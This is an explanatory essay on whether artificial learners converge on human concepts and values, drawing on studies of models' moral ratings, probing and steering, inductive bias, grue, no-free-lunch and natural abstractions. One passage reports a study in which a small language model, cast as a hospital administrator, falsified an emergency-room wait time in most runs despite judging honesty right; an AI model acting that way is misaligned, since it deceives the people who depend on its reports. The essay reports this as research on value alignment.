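# Whether artificial learners would converge on human concepts and values

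## What would it mean for a machine to share our concepts and values?

A learner is any system that forms general rules or categories from examples or experience, such as a neural network, a crow or a child. Human learners develop concepts, such as *dog*, *promise* and *unfair*, which are ways of grouping cases that help them predict, infer and act. They also develop values, which are things they act to bring about or protect. Philosophers have long disputed whether a mind with a different build and history would arrive at the same concepts and values. Machine learning lets researchers test part of that dispute by experiment, because some learners other than people can now answer questions about fairness, and researchers can examine their internal workings. The question also matters in practice, since Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that an AI system must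 have the concepts in which people frame their values before anyone can give it those values.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and four language models (programs trained to continue text) to rate 30 short acts from −4, extremely unethical, to +4, extremely ethical. One act was a runner cheating in a marathon by taking a shortcut to win. People rated it −2.5 on average, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated it −3.8. Across all 30 acts, the correlation between the human averages and each model's ratings was at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. On this evidence, the models have the concept of cheating.

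Then the researchers changed a few words. In one case, the runner now *ran* on the course in order to win. The human average rose to +1.2, while GPT-4o-mini gave −3.9. Changing "cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him" to "to *shave* him" raised the human average from −2.9 to +0.5 but barely changed the model's rating. Across the reworded acts, the models' correlations with human ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Close to 190 people rated each version, so noise in the human averages explains little of the drop. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well pass this test. But nobody could have determined from the first 30 answers whether they came from a system with a concept of cheating or from one that tracks which phrases usually attract blame.

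### Three claims

People tend to conflate three claims when they talk about machines "sharing our concepts". The first is that different learners converge on similar concepts, whether or not those concepts are human. The second is that learners converge on human concepts. The third, and most demanding, is that they come to hold human values. Holding a value means being motivated by it, which is different from grasping it well enough to apply the concept correctly.

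Artificial learners can converge with each other without converging with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the diagnoses that human raters had settled on at only 0.52 to 0.60. The models' errors also tended in the same direction. Before the human raters settled their differences, they had agreed with each other less than the models did, by 0.17 to 0.19. The models were therefore about as close to the settled diagnoses as one rater was to the other, but much of the models' agreement with each other was not shared by any person.

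Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found the same pattern with people who had no instructions. They compared the sentences that 18 models ranked as most important in 120 web documents with the sentences that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model picks 14. Two readers share about 4 of their picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, share nearly 9. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other.

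A learner can also have a human concept without holding the value that goes with it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a story about Dana, who works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and the state pays a bonus for anything under 30 that funds three jobs, including Dana's. The model reliably chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but when the prompt put it in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. People do this too, so a lapse under pressure does not prove that a value is absent, but it does show that a learner can judge correctly what should be done and still not do it.

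Values depend on concepts much more than the reverse. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, argues that what a person can value depends on the concepts that person has. Their later paper gives the example of a young child who thinks a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one with the same amount in it. An adult and a child who both want fair shares may therefore still disagree about how to pour. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the example of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, which must have paperclips in its model of the world before it can want them. But someone can understand a concept without sharing the values associated with it, as a confidence trickster can understand trust very well without caring about being trustworthy.

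### How a network learns, and how to look inside it

A neural network is a large collection of simple units in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful. The network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over an enormous number of examples. Nobody programs the categories into the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

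For each input, each layer of the network produces a pattern of activity that researchers can write down as a list of numbers. This list is the network's representation of the input. The more similar two inputs' lists are, the closer together the inputs lie.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of mostly human writing. This rewards it for tracking whatever helps prediction, including people's moods, since an angry customer writes differently from a contented one. In post-training, developers train the model further to shape its behavior, typically so that it answers as a helpful assistant. They cannot specify the right response to every situation, and in the situations they haven't covered, the model draws on what it absorbed in pretraining.

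In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) show the two main tools for looking inside a model. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then recorded the model's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result for each emotion was a direction, a list of numbers pointing towards, say, *afraid*. Such a direction can serve as a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a network's representations carry particular information. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the probe readings shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous, though the rest of the wording stayed the same.

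In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the network's activity and checks whether its behaviour changes. Sofroniew and colleagues scored how strongly the model preferred each of 64 activities, using the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Adding the *blissful* direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding *hostile* lowered it by 303.

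### Four levels of match

These tools make it possible to ask separately about several ways in which a machine's concept can match a human one.

| Level of match | Test | How a learner can pass and still lack the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on familiar cases | Behaviour on standard examples | It tracks phrases or backgrounds that usually go with the answer |
| Verdicts on new cases | Behaviour on cases that separate the concept from its usual companions | A different rule happens to fit the cases chosen |
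| Internal organisation | Similarity judgements; probes | The information is there but does little |
| Role in inference and action | Steering, or removing a direction | The same direction also carries a neighbouring concept |

The marathon runner example shows a gap between familiar and new cases, and the same gap exists outside language. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had attached the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Ordinary wolf photographs would never reveal this, because they show the animal and the snow together. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a harsher test, using images generated to target each of four vision models. Even on images that all ten human viewers put in the same category, the models agreed with them 45 to 55 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Because the images were designed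 to expose failures, the result is weak evidence about how the models classify everyday photographs. It does show that models can agree with people on everyday photographs while using very different rules.

Internal organisation concerns which cases a learner treats as alike. Researchers can measure it by asking people and models the same questions about many cases and comparing the patterns in their answers. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared how 72 people and eight language models rated 270 everyday scenes, covering 15 emotions, on 17 questions such as how pleasant the situation was. The broad layout of the emotions was similar for people and models. The models' ratings, however, varied much less within a single emotion and differed more between emotions, which researchers would miss if they asked only for the right emotion word.

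Probes measure how a network organises information internally, but they can detect information that the network hardly uses. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict from one model's activity whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the information the probes relied on changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of the models' answers.

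Philosophers care about how a system uses an internal state because correlation alone cannot settle what the state represents. A state that becomes active for dogs, and also for a horse in bad light, could stand for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, look for the answer in the state's function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise requires a representation to play a causal part in behaviour, on the grounds that almost everything correlates with something.

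Moral concepts show why the levels need separate tests. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 open models using pairs of phrases that differed in a moral standard or in another standard, such as manners or prudence. The models' likeliest answer about which standard was at stake matched the human annotators' 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Yet the components that shifted a verdict on theft shifted a verdict on rudeness just as much. Removing or swapping the direction that marked a case as moral reduced the preference for the better act by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested this way. So these models distinguish moral wrongs from bad manners but judge both with mostly the same components. That need not make them unlike us, since psychologists disagree about whether human moral judgement is a separate faculty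 or one use of a general one.

A concept's role also includes what a learner can do with it unprompted. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked language models from 2024 to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently chose the most equal outcome from a menu, as people tend to, but rarely produced one when they had to devise the division themselves. Weak calculation may explain some of this gap. Either way, recognising a fair division and working one out are different abilities, so a test of one does not establish the other.

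### Where agreement could come from

Two learners may match for any of four reasons. The world may contain regularities so useful that a wide range of learners would summarise it in the same way; such a summary is called a natural abstraction. The learners may have had the same data, or the same task. Or their design may favour the same generalisations, a tendency known as inductive bias.

Experimenters can vary some of these one at a time. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on identical images of coloured shapes and digits and changed only the labels. The tasks ranged from no overlap, where one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, to full overlap, where both learned shape, digit and colour. The more the tasks overlapped, the more alike the networks' representations became.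 In other experiments, more overlap in the training data also made representations more alike, and overlap in both task and data had the strongest effect. Design also matters. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks with random weights scored higher on a standard measure of similarity than trained ones, 0.86 against 0.61, so a high score need not reflect anything the networks learned about the world.

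The main confound in this subject is that language models learn about the world largely from people's descriptions of it. A model that groups acts into fair and unfair as people do may have found a distinction that any capable learner would find, or it may have copied ours. Delphi is the clearest case of copying. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that its makers trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgements, so its agreement with people is what the training aimed for. Ordinary pretraining does something similar less directly. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that predicting language is enough to produce human-like conceptual structure. This shows how much text can transmit, but not which concepts a learner would form without it.

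Looking inside the model does not remove the problem. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that human writing already contains rich relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, which a model may inherit by compressing that writing. Steering would still work on an inherited concept, since the model uses it to predict text. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of using language models in linguistics, discusses a thought experiment by one of those critics, Philip Resnik. Aliens land on Earth, learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and let us examine their brains. If we found the concept of *fairness* in their brains, we would learn something about the aliens, but very little about what they thought before they landed.

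Today's models can still have human concepts if they copied them from us. Children learn *fair* largely from other people, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept. But copying makes the models' agreement with us weaker evidence that minds in general would agree with us. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence that learners converge, because many large models have trained on overlapping collections of web text. To find out what a learner would arrive at independently, researchers need learners that had no human examples to copy.

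## Why does data alone not settle which concept is learned?

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so two learners can see the same cases, get all of them right and still learn different concepts. Suppose a learner watches two people share twelve coins after each day's work. Each day, both have worked the same number of hours, and each takes six coins. The learner may conclude that fair shares are equal or, equally plausibly, that they are proportional to work. If one person later works three hours and the other works one, the first rule gives them six coins each, while the second gives nine to the person who worked longer and three to the other.

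Bayes' rule shows why more days of equal work would not have helped. For a hypothesis h and data D, it states that P(h|D) ∝ P(D|h)P(h). In words, the probability of a hypothesis after the data is proportional to its probability beforehand, called the prior, multiplied by how strongly it predicted the data. To compare the two rules, divide one by the other:

P(equal|D) / P(work|D) = [P(D|equal) / P(D|work)] × [P(equal) / P(work)]

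Both rules predict six coins each on every day of equal work, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the prior odds don't change. After a thousand such days, a learner that began at 4 to 1 in favour of equal shares is still at 4 to 1, and one that began at 1 to 4 is still at 1 to 4. These odds express the learner's inductive bias as a number. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to neural networks, where only the prior makes one function more probable than another if both fit the training data perfectly.

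A learner's probabilities can change quickly when it sees a case where the rules predict different divisions. Suppose people follow their rule 95 per cent of the time and otherwise divide the coins as the other rule would. The learner that favoured equal shares sees the three-hour worker take nine coins. Its probability for the proportional rule rises from 20 to 83 per cent, and to 99 per cent after a second such day. So learners with opposite priors can converge if the data include cases where their rules differ and neither learner gave the right rule a prior of zero. But there are always other rules that fit the same data. "In proportion to work, but never fewer than three coins" fits every day so far, and only a day with a more unequal split of work would distinguish it from the simple proportional rule.

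### Green, grue and the sense of similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955) that even the simplest generalisation has rivals of this kind. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. With suitable definitions, the same observations can support any prediction. Goodman defined "emeroses" as emeralds examined before t and roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue, which supports the prediction that roses examined after t will be blue.

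*Grue* seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but which definitions need a date depends on the words a learner starts with. Goodman showed this by defining "bleen" as blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with *grue* and *bleen* would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think that our word was the one that needed a date. The form of the two generalisations therefore doesn't determine which is right, and Goodman concluded that regularities can be found anywhere.

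The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that, despite the symmetry, green and grue differ in how people recognize them. People can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell that it is grue they also need to know the date. Similarly, a classifier that receives only pixels can't form the concept *grue* because it has no access to the date. The choice of inputs thus rules out some concepts before learning begins. It doesn't settle the coin example, though, because a learner that is given how long people worked can use either rule.

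Goodman's solution was to trust the words with the longest record in past predictions, which he called entrenched. On that account, a learner with a different history of predictions could have different entrenched words and be no less reasonable than we are. W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) appealed to an innate sense of which things are alike, which comes before words. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some standard of similarity, no example would bear on one new case more than on any other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that although Quine was a behaviourist, he thought learning a language required a significant innate endowment.

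Quine thought our inherited sense of similarity suits the world because natural selection favoured ancestors whose expectations came true. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that this sense shifts as a person matures, towards the similarities that scientific theories pick out. For example, a child may group whales with fish, but a biologist would not. Groupings that reflect how the world is, and not just our interests, are called natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the chemical elements as the standard example.

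Quine's reply gives reasons both for and against expecting convergence. An artificial learner did not inherit our way of seeing colours or any social drives that people are born with. But the pressure to predict well, which on Quine's account reshapes our standards, also acts on machines, and it might lead very different learners to the concept of a chemical element. It is much less clear that this pressure would lead them to the concept *fair*. Quine's evolutionary account explains why we expect green emeralds, but it doesn't prove that we are right to. Selection has only tested expectations about cases before t, so its record fits a grue-like sense of similarity as well as it fits ours.

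### No free lunch

David Wolpert formalized the problem in 1996 in what people now call the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns rules that assign one of r possible outputs to each input in a finite set, without noise. A learner sees the outputs for some inputs, which are selected without regard to the rule, and its errors are counted only on the inputs it has not seen. If we average over all possible rules with equal weight, every learner has the same expected error, 1 − 1/r, which is what random guessing would achieve.

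With seven yes/no inputs, there are 2^7 = 128 possible input patterns. After a learner has seen the answers to 64 of them, 2^64 rules (about 2 × 10^19) still fit. For any pattern it has not seen, exactly half of those rules answer yes and half answer no, so whatever the learner predicts will be right under half of them. This is true for a careful statistician and for a learner that always predicts the opposite of the trend.

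Wolpert's theorem depends on weighting all possible rules equally. If rules were drawn that way, past cases would carry no information about unseen ones, and nearly every rule would have almost no pattern. There are fewer than 2^108 binary descriptions shorter than 108 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the 2^128 rules on seven inputs has a description that short. The theorem establishes that a learner without a bias cannot generalise. But real environments are far more regular, so it does not show that all learners do equally well in our world, or that no bias could suit most of the tasks found in it. It also leaves open whether learners agree, since two learners with the same bias would make identical predictions in Wolpert's average world and both do no better than chance.

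### Where a network's biases come from

The design of an ordinary neural network gives it a prior, even though nobody writes one in. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) demonstrated this in *What they do when in doubt*, with an experiment much like the coin example. They trained networks on strings such as "aabaa", for which the right answer was "b". A network could learn to give the middle symbol or the third symbol from the left. The two rules agree on the training strings but differ on longer ones. Two common architectures, the LSTM and the transformer, tended to give the middle symbol, while convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols, tended to count from the left.

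The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, could add its own bias by reaching some solutions more easily than others. This effect looks modest in small networks. Mingard and colleagues predicted the functions that trained networks would find, relying largely on the functions the same networks produce with random weights. They add that the optimiser probably matters more in large models, where it helps the network develop new features.

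The objective, the score that training tries to improve, settles which distinctions pay, as Li and colleagues showed with their coloured shapes and digits.

The order of examples matters because a network learns from its errors. If it sees only days of equal work and learns to divide the coins equally, its error on further days of that kind is zero, so they don't change what it has learned. The network's random starting point also matters. Ritter and colleagues found in 2017 that image classifiers tended to group objects by shape rather than colour, as children do. The strength of this tendency varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting point, although they were almost equally accurate.

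### The pull towards simple rules

One bias turns up across many kinds of network. Large networks can have far more adjustable weights than training examples, and enough flexibility to memorise random labels. Statistical theory long suggested that such networks would memorise their examples and fail on new ones, yet in practice they generalise well. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the explanation in networks that had not yet learned anything. Set a network's weights at random and it computes some function, which one can write out as a table with an answer for every input. Repeat this many times, and the share of trials that give a function f is its prior probability, P(f). A result from information theory puts a ceiling on it:

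P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the function's complexity, ideally the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its table. No general method can compute that length, so researchers estimate it by how far a compression algorithm shrinks the table. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound, and 20 extra bits lower it about a millionfold. A complex function therefore cannot be common, though a simple one may still be rare. The bound holds when the map from weights to functions is simple to describe and many settings of the weights give the same function. It does not prove that any particular network has a bias, so researchers have to test for one by experiment.

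Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, which can compute almost any of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all the frequent ones were simple. If every function were equally likely, even one repeat would be extremely unlikely. A curve fitted to the frequencies puts the probability of the most common function at about 1 in 89. Simpler functions also tended to be more probable in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

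This left open whether the bias was what made networks generalise, since nobody had found a way to vary its strength. Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference for simple functions by widening the spread of the random starting weights in networks with a particular kind of unit. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made a mistake, then tested both on the other 64. The weakly biased network did much worse when the true rule was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, whatever the rule.

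The weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. That was not enough to make a simple function the likely outcome, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another. If the probability falls only slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), where K is the complexity in bits, a level 100 bits higher becomes about 1,000 times more likely, and complex functions far outweigh simple ones. Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, although those networks were too big for the full calculation.

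A bias that so many networks share gives more reason to expect them to converge with each other than to expect them to converge on human concepts. The equal-shares rule is shorter than the proportional one because it ignores the hours, so a learner biased toward simplicity might adopt it even if the people it watched had been paying by the hour. Snow is easier to detect than a wolf, and a network can forecast orbits well without finding the law of gravity. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, because they probably rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. It tests for such shortcuts by checking whether a very small network can solve the task.

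A preference for simplicity does not rule out *grue* either. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, and the grue rule is shorter in a language whose basic terms are *grue* and *bleen*. Measures of complexity based on two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters for long tables, but it can change which of two short rules counts as simpler. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure of complexity best captures the regularities of the real world, and Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

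### Shape and texture

The best-known comparison between human and machine biases concerns pictures. When young children learn a name for a new object, they usually extend it to other things of the same shape, even if the colour or material differs. In ordinary photographs, shape and surface appear together, as the wolves and snow did.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and neural networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, chose the shape 22 per cent of the time. The researchers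 then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained the same architecture again. The retrained network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The original preference for texture therefore came largely from the training photographs, in which texture was a useful clue, and was not a fixed property of the architecture.

That result is now out of date. By 2023, Dehghani and colleagues had reported 87 per cent for ViT-22B, a much larger vision model from Google. That same year, Jaini and colleagues reported 99 per cent, slightly above the human figure, for Imagen, an image generator they had turned into a classifier. Other researchers have changed the input, for instance by showing a network each picture at several resolutions at once. But this score measures only one preference, and a model that chooses shape as often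 as people do may still fail on images like those described earlier, which were built to expose the weaknesses of vision models.

### Measuring and changing a learner's biases

Cue-conflict pictures work because the experimenters already knew which two rules to compare. Iterated learning can reveal a bias without that knowledge. It works like the game of Chinese whispers. One learner sees some examples, infers a rule and uses it to produce new examples, which are all that the next learner sees. If h is one learner's rule, d the examples it produces and h′ the next learner's rule, then the chance of passing from h to h′ is

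P(h′|h) = Σ_d P(h′|d) P(d|h)

Suppose that the learners share a prior, that each generation learns from examples produced by the last, and that each learner picks a rule with the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it. If one generation's rules are distributed according to the prior, the next generation's will be too. As long as the chain can get from any rule to any other, it will converge to this distribution from any starting point. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* recounts the finding from earlier Bayesian models that the influence of the first examples vanishes over the generations and only the prior is left. If the prior favours equal shares of the coins by 4 to 1, a long chain of learners would spend about 80 per cent of its generations on that rule, even if the first learner paid strictly by the hour.

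In 2025 Imel and Zaslavsky ran such chains with language models in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression*. They began by assigning made-up names to colours at random. A model saw some of the colours with their names, then named the colours itself, and its answers became the examples for the next round. Over the rounds, the random systems became orderly and came to resemble the colour vocabularies of real languages. They also came closer to the best possible trade-off between using few words and telling listeners which colour the speaker means. Earlier chains of human learners had changed in the same way. So the models have a human-like bias about colour. The chain doesn't show where that bias came from, and the models may have absorbed it from human writing.

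Researchers can also install a prior on purpose, as McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wrote down a prior over simple artificial languages that favours patterns such as repetition and nesting, and drew many languages from it. A network practised learning each one from a few examples. After each attempt, an outer round of training adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next language faster. These starting weights came to carry the chosen prior. The network could then learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, about as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule explicitly. It could also learn from millions of words of ordinary English, which would have been far too much for that program.

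People can supply the bias less formally, through verbal descriptions. Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to uncover hidden patterns on a board and also to predict people's descriptions of those patterns. The prediction task made the agents better on boards that people had designed and worse on boards that a machine had generated. As the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest, a bias that helped with one family of patterns hurt performance on another.

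Some alignment researchers hope to extend this approach from patterns to character. Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases* describes a research agenda, with roughly four full-time researchers, that aims to find out how people learn trust and honesty so that future AI systems might learn them the same way. Researchers can easily write down a prior over artificial languages by listing the languages and giving each a probability, but nobody has yet written down a prior for honesty.

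## Why might different learners arrive at the same abstractions?

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so different learners will converge only if something leads them to favour the same rules. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested that limited resources and a scarcity of simple ideas could do this. His essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) argues that these pressures would have led humans and extraterrestrials to the same concepts, so the two species could talk if the aliens wanted to cooperate.

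The argument from resources starts with memory. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2^50) subsets of features, so a creature that stored whole scenes would hardly ever meet the same one twice and could not learn from experience. It does better to pick out things that persist from one scene to the next, and causes that connect its actions to their results. Minsky therefore expected every intelligence to have symbols for objects, causes and goals. This explains why a mind would divide the world into objects, but not why different minds would pick out the same ones.

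Different learners might arrive at the same abstractions because simple ideas are scarce. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the simplest Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a short table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which amounts to counting. Minsky inferred that a machine with a different way of counting would need a much longer table, so a mind that tries simple ideas first would find ordinary counting long before any alternative.

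Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9, and once we have fixed everything else, we have only renamed the old numbers. If we instead declare that 139 and 145 are equal, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, so the numbers no longer work for ordinary counting. Minsky's explanation was that a short set of rules has a vast number of consequences, and there are too few short sets of rules to produce every slight variation on those consequences.

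Like the simplicity bias of neural networks, this argument depends on the language used to write the rules. Minsky called his own arguments very weak. Arithmetic was his only worked example, and he warned that introspection is a poor guide to which everyday concepts are simple. Standing feels easy because complex machinery in the brain controls it, and *fair* might feel simple for the same reason. Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants. He thought we and the aliens might share enough economics to arrange a trade, but we could do that without agreeing on whether the trade was fair.

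### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Minsky looked for common concepts among the simplest programs, whereas the alignment researcher John Wentworth looks for them in the physical world. Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away. When a large number of balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any slight uncertainty about where they started grows with each collision, until nobody can predict their positions. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Similarly, a gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but one needs only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

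Wentworth's hypothesis, from *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), combines three claims. For most systems, a few numbers can summarize the information that is relevant far away. A wide variety of learners will come to use those summaries. And the summaries are people's everyday concepts, such as *tree* and *car*. Any of these claims could fail without the others. A system might have a short summary that some learners never use, or all learners might use summaries that people have no word for.

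The claim about low dimension has the most direct support. Billions of variables, such as the phase of the moon, could in principle affect how fast a sled slides down a hill, but controlling about a dozen makes the speed repeatable. Wentworth also simulated a random network of variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The relationship between the regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. The simulation couldn't show whether these dimensions match human concepts, since people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

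Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate this with the gear. A learner could track the gear's speed, its temperature, or any weighted sum of the two. Because the weights can vary continuously, there are infinitely many such sums. If Wentworth is right, learners use speed and temperature but not the blends. This would help explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples, since there would be few candidates for its meaning.

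Discreteness would also limit how much a learner's goals affect its concepts. An alien with no interest in the surface of the Earth might have no concept of a tree, but on Wentworth's view it would not have a concept slightly different from *tree*. Its values would only determine which abstractions it chose from a set fixed by the world. Wentworth argues that small variations don't matter, in response to the objection that concepts might vary continuously with a learner's goals, senses and training. Different methods of sorting the same data might find six, three or two clusters and disagree slightly about their edges, but they won't produce a continuous range of groupings in between.

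### Natural latents

Even learners that make identical predictions can explain what they see differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one such learner's concepts are guaranteed to be recoverable from another's. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might observe there. Each posits a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains how the two parts are related. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

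The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if the two parts are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. A latent variable Λ′ satisfies *redundancy* if each part is enough on its own to work out its value, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

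Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because any small patch of the frame shows it. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Any sizeable region reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the motions of molecules in well-separated regions are almost independent.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same observations, then Λ determines Λ′. Mediation makes the two parts of the observations independent once Λ is fixed. If Λ′ could still be either red or blue at that point, there would be some chance that the first part indicated red while the second indicated blue. Redundancy rules this out, because both parts must always give the same answer. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

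If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so any latent variable that Bob uses to explain the relationship between the two parts will determine it. If Bob's is natural too, each determines the other, so both learners have the same information, even if they represent it differently.

The redundancy condition is necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since someone who already knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either part alone, as the redundancy condition requires.

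Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors ruined it. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors using entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The outcome of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing either part alone, and let ε_med be the amount of information that the two parts still share once Λ is known. Then

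H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If both errors are small, Λ almost determines Λ′. The bound grows in proportion to the errors, so an approximately natural concept can be translated approximately.

### A thousand flips of a biased coin

Suppose that Alice and Bob watch 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, though neither knows this at the start. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Given the coin's bias, the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately. The standard error of an estimate from 500 flips is

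√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

About two times in three, the first half will contain between 340 and 360 heads, giving an estimate within 0.02 of the true bias. The second half alone is equally likely to give an estimate that close.

Alice might explain the flips by the coin's bias. Bob might have no concept of bias and just remember the first 500 flips. Alice could still recover the bias from his list to within about 0.02.

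The approximation takes some care, because no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover from either half of the flips, but weakens mediation. If Alice knows only that the bias is between 0.65 and 0.75, many heads in the first half still suggest that it is near the top of that range, so she would expect more heads in the second half too.

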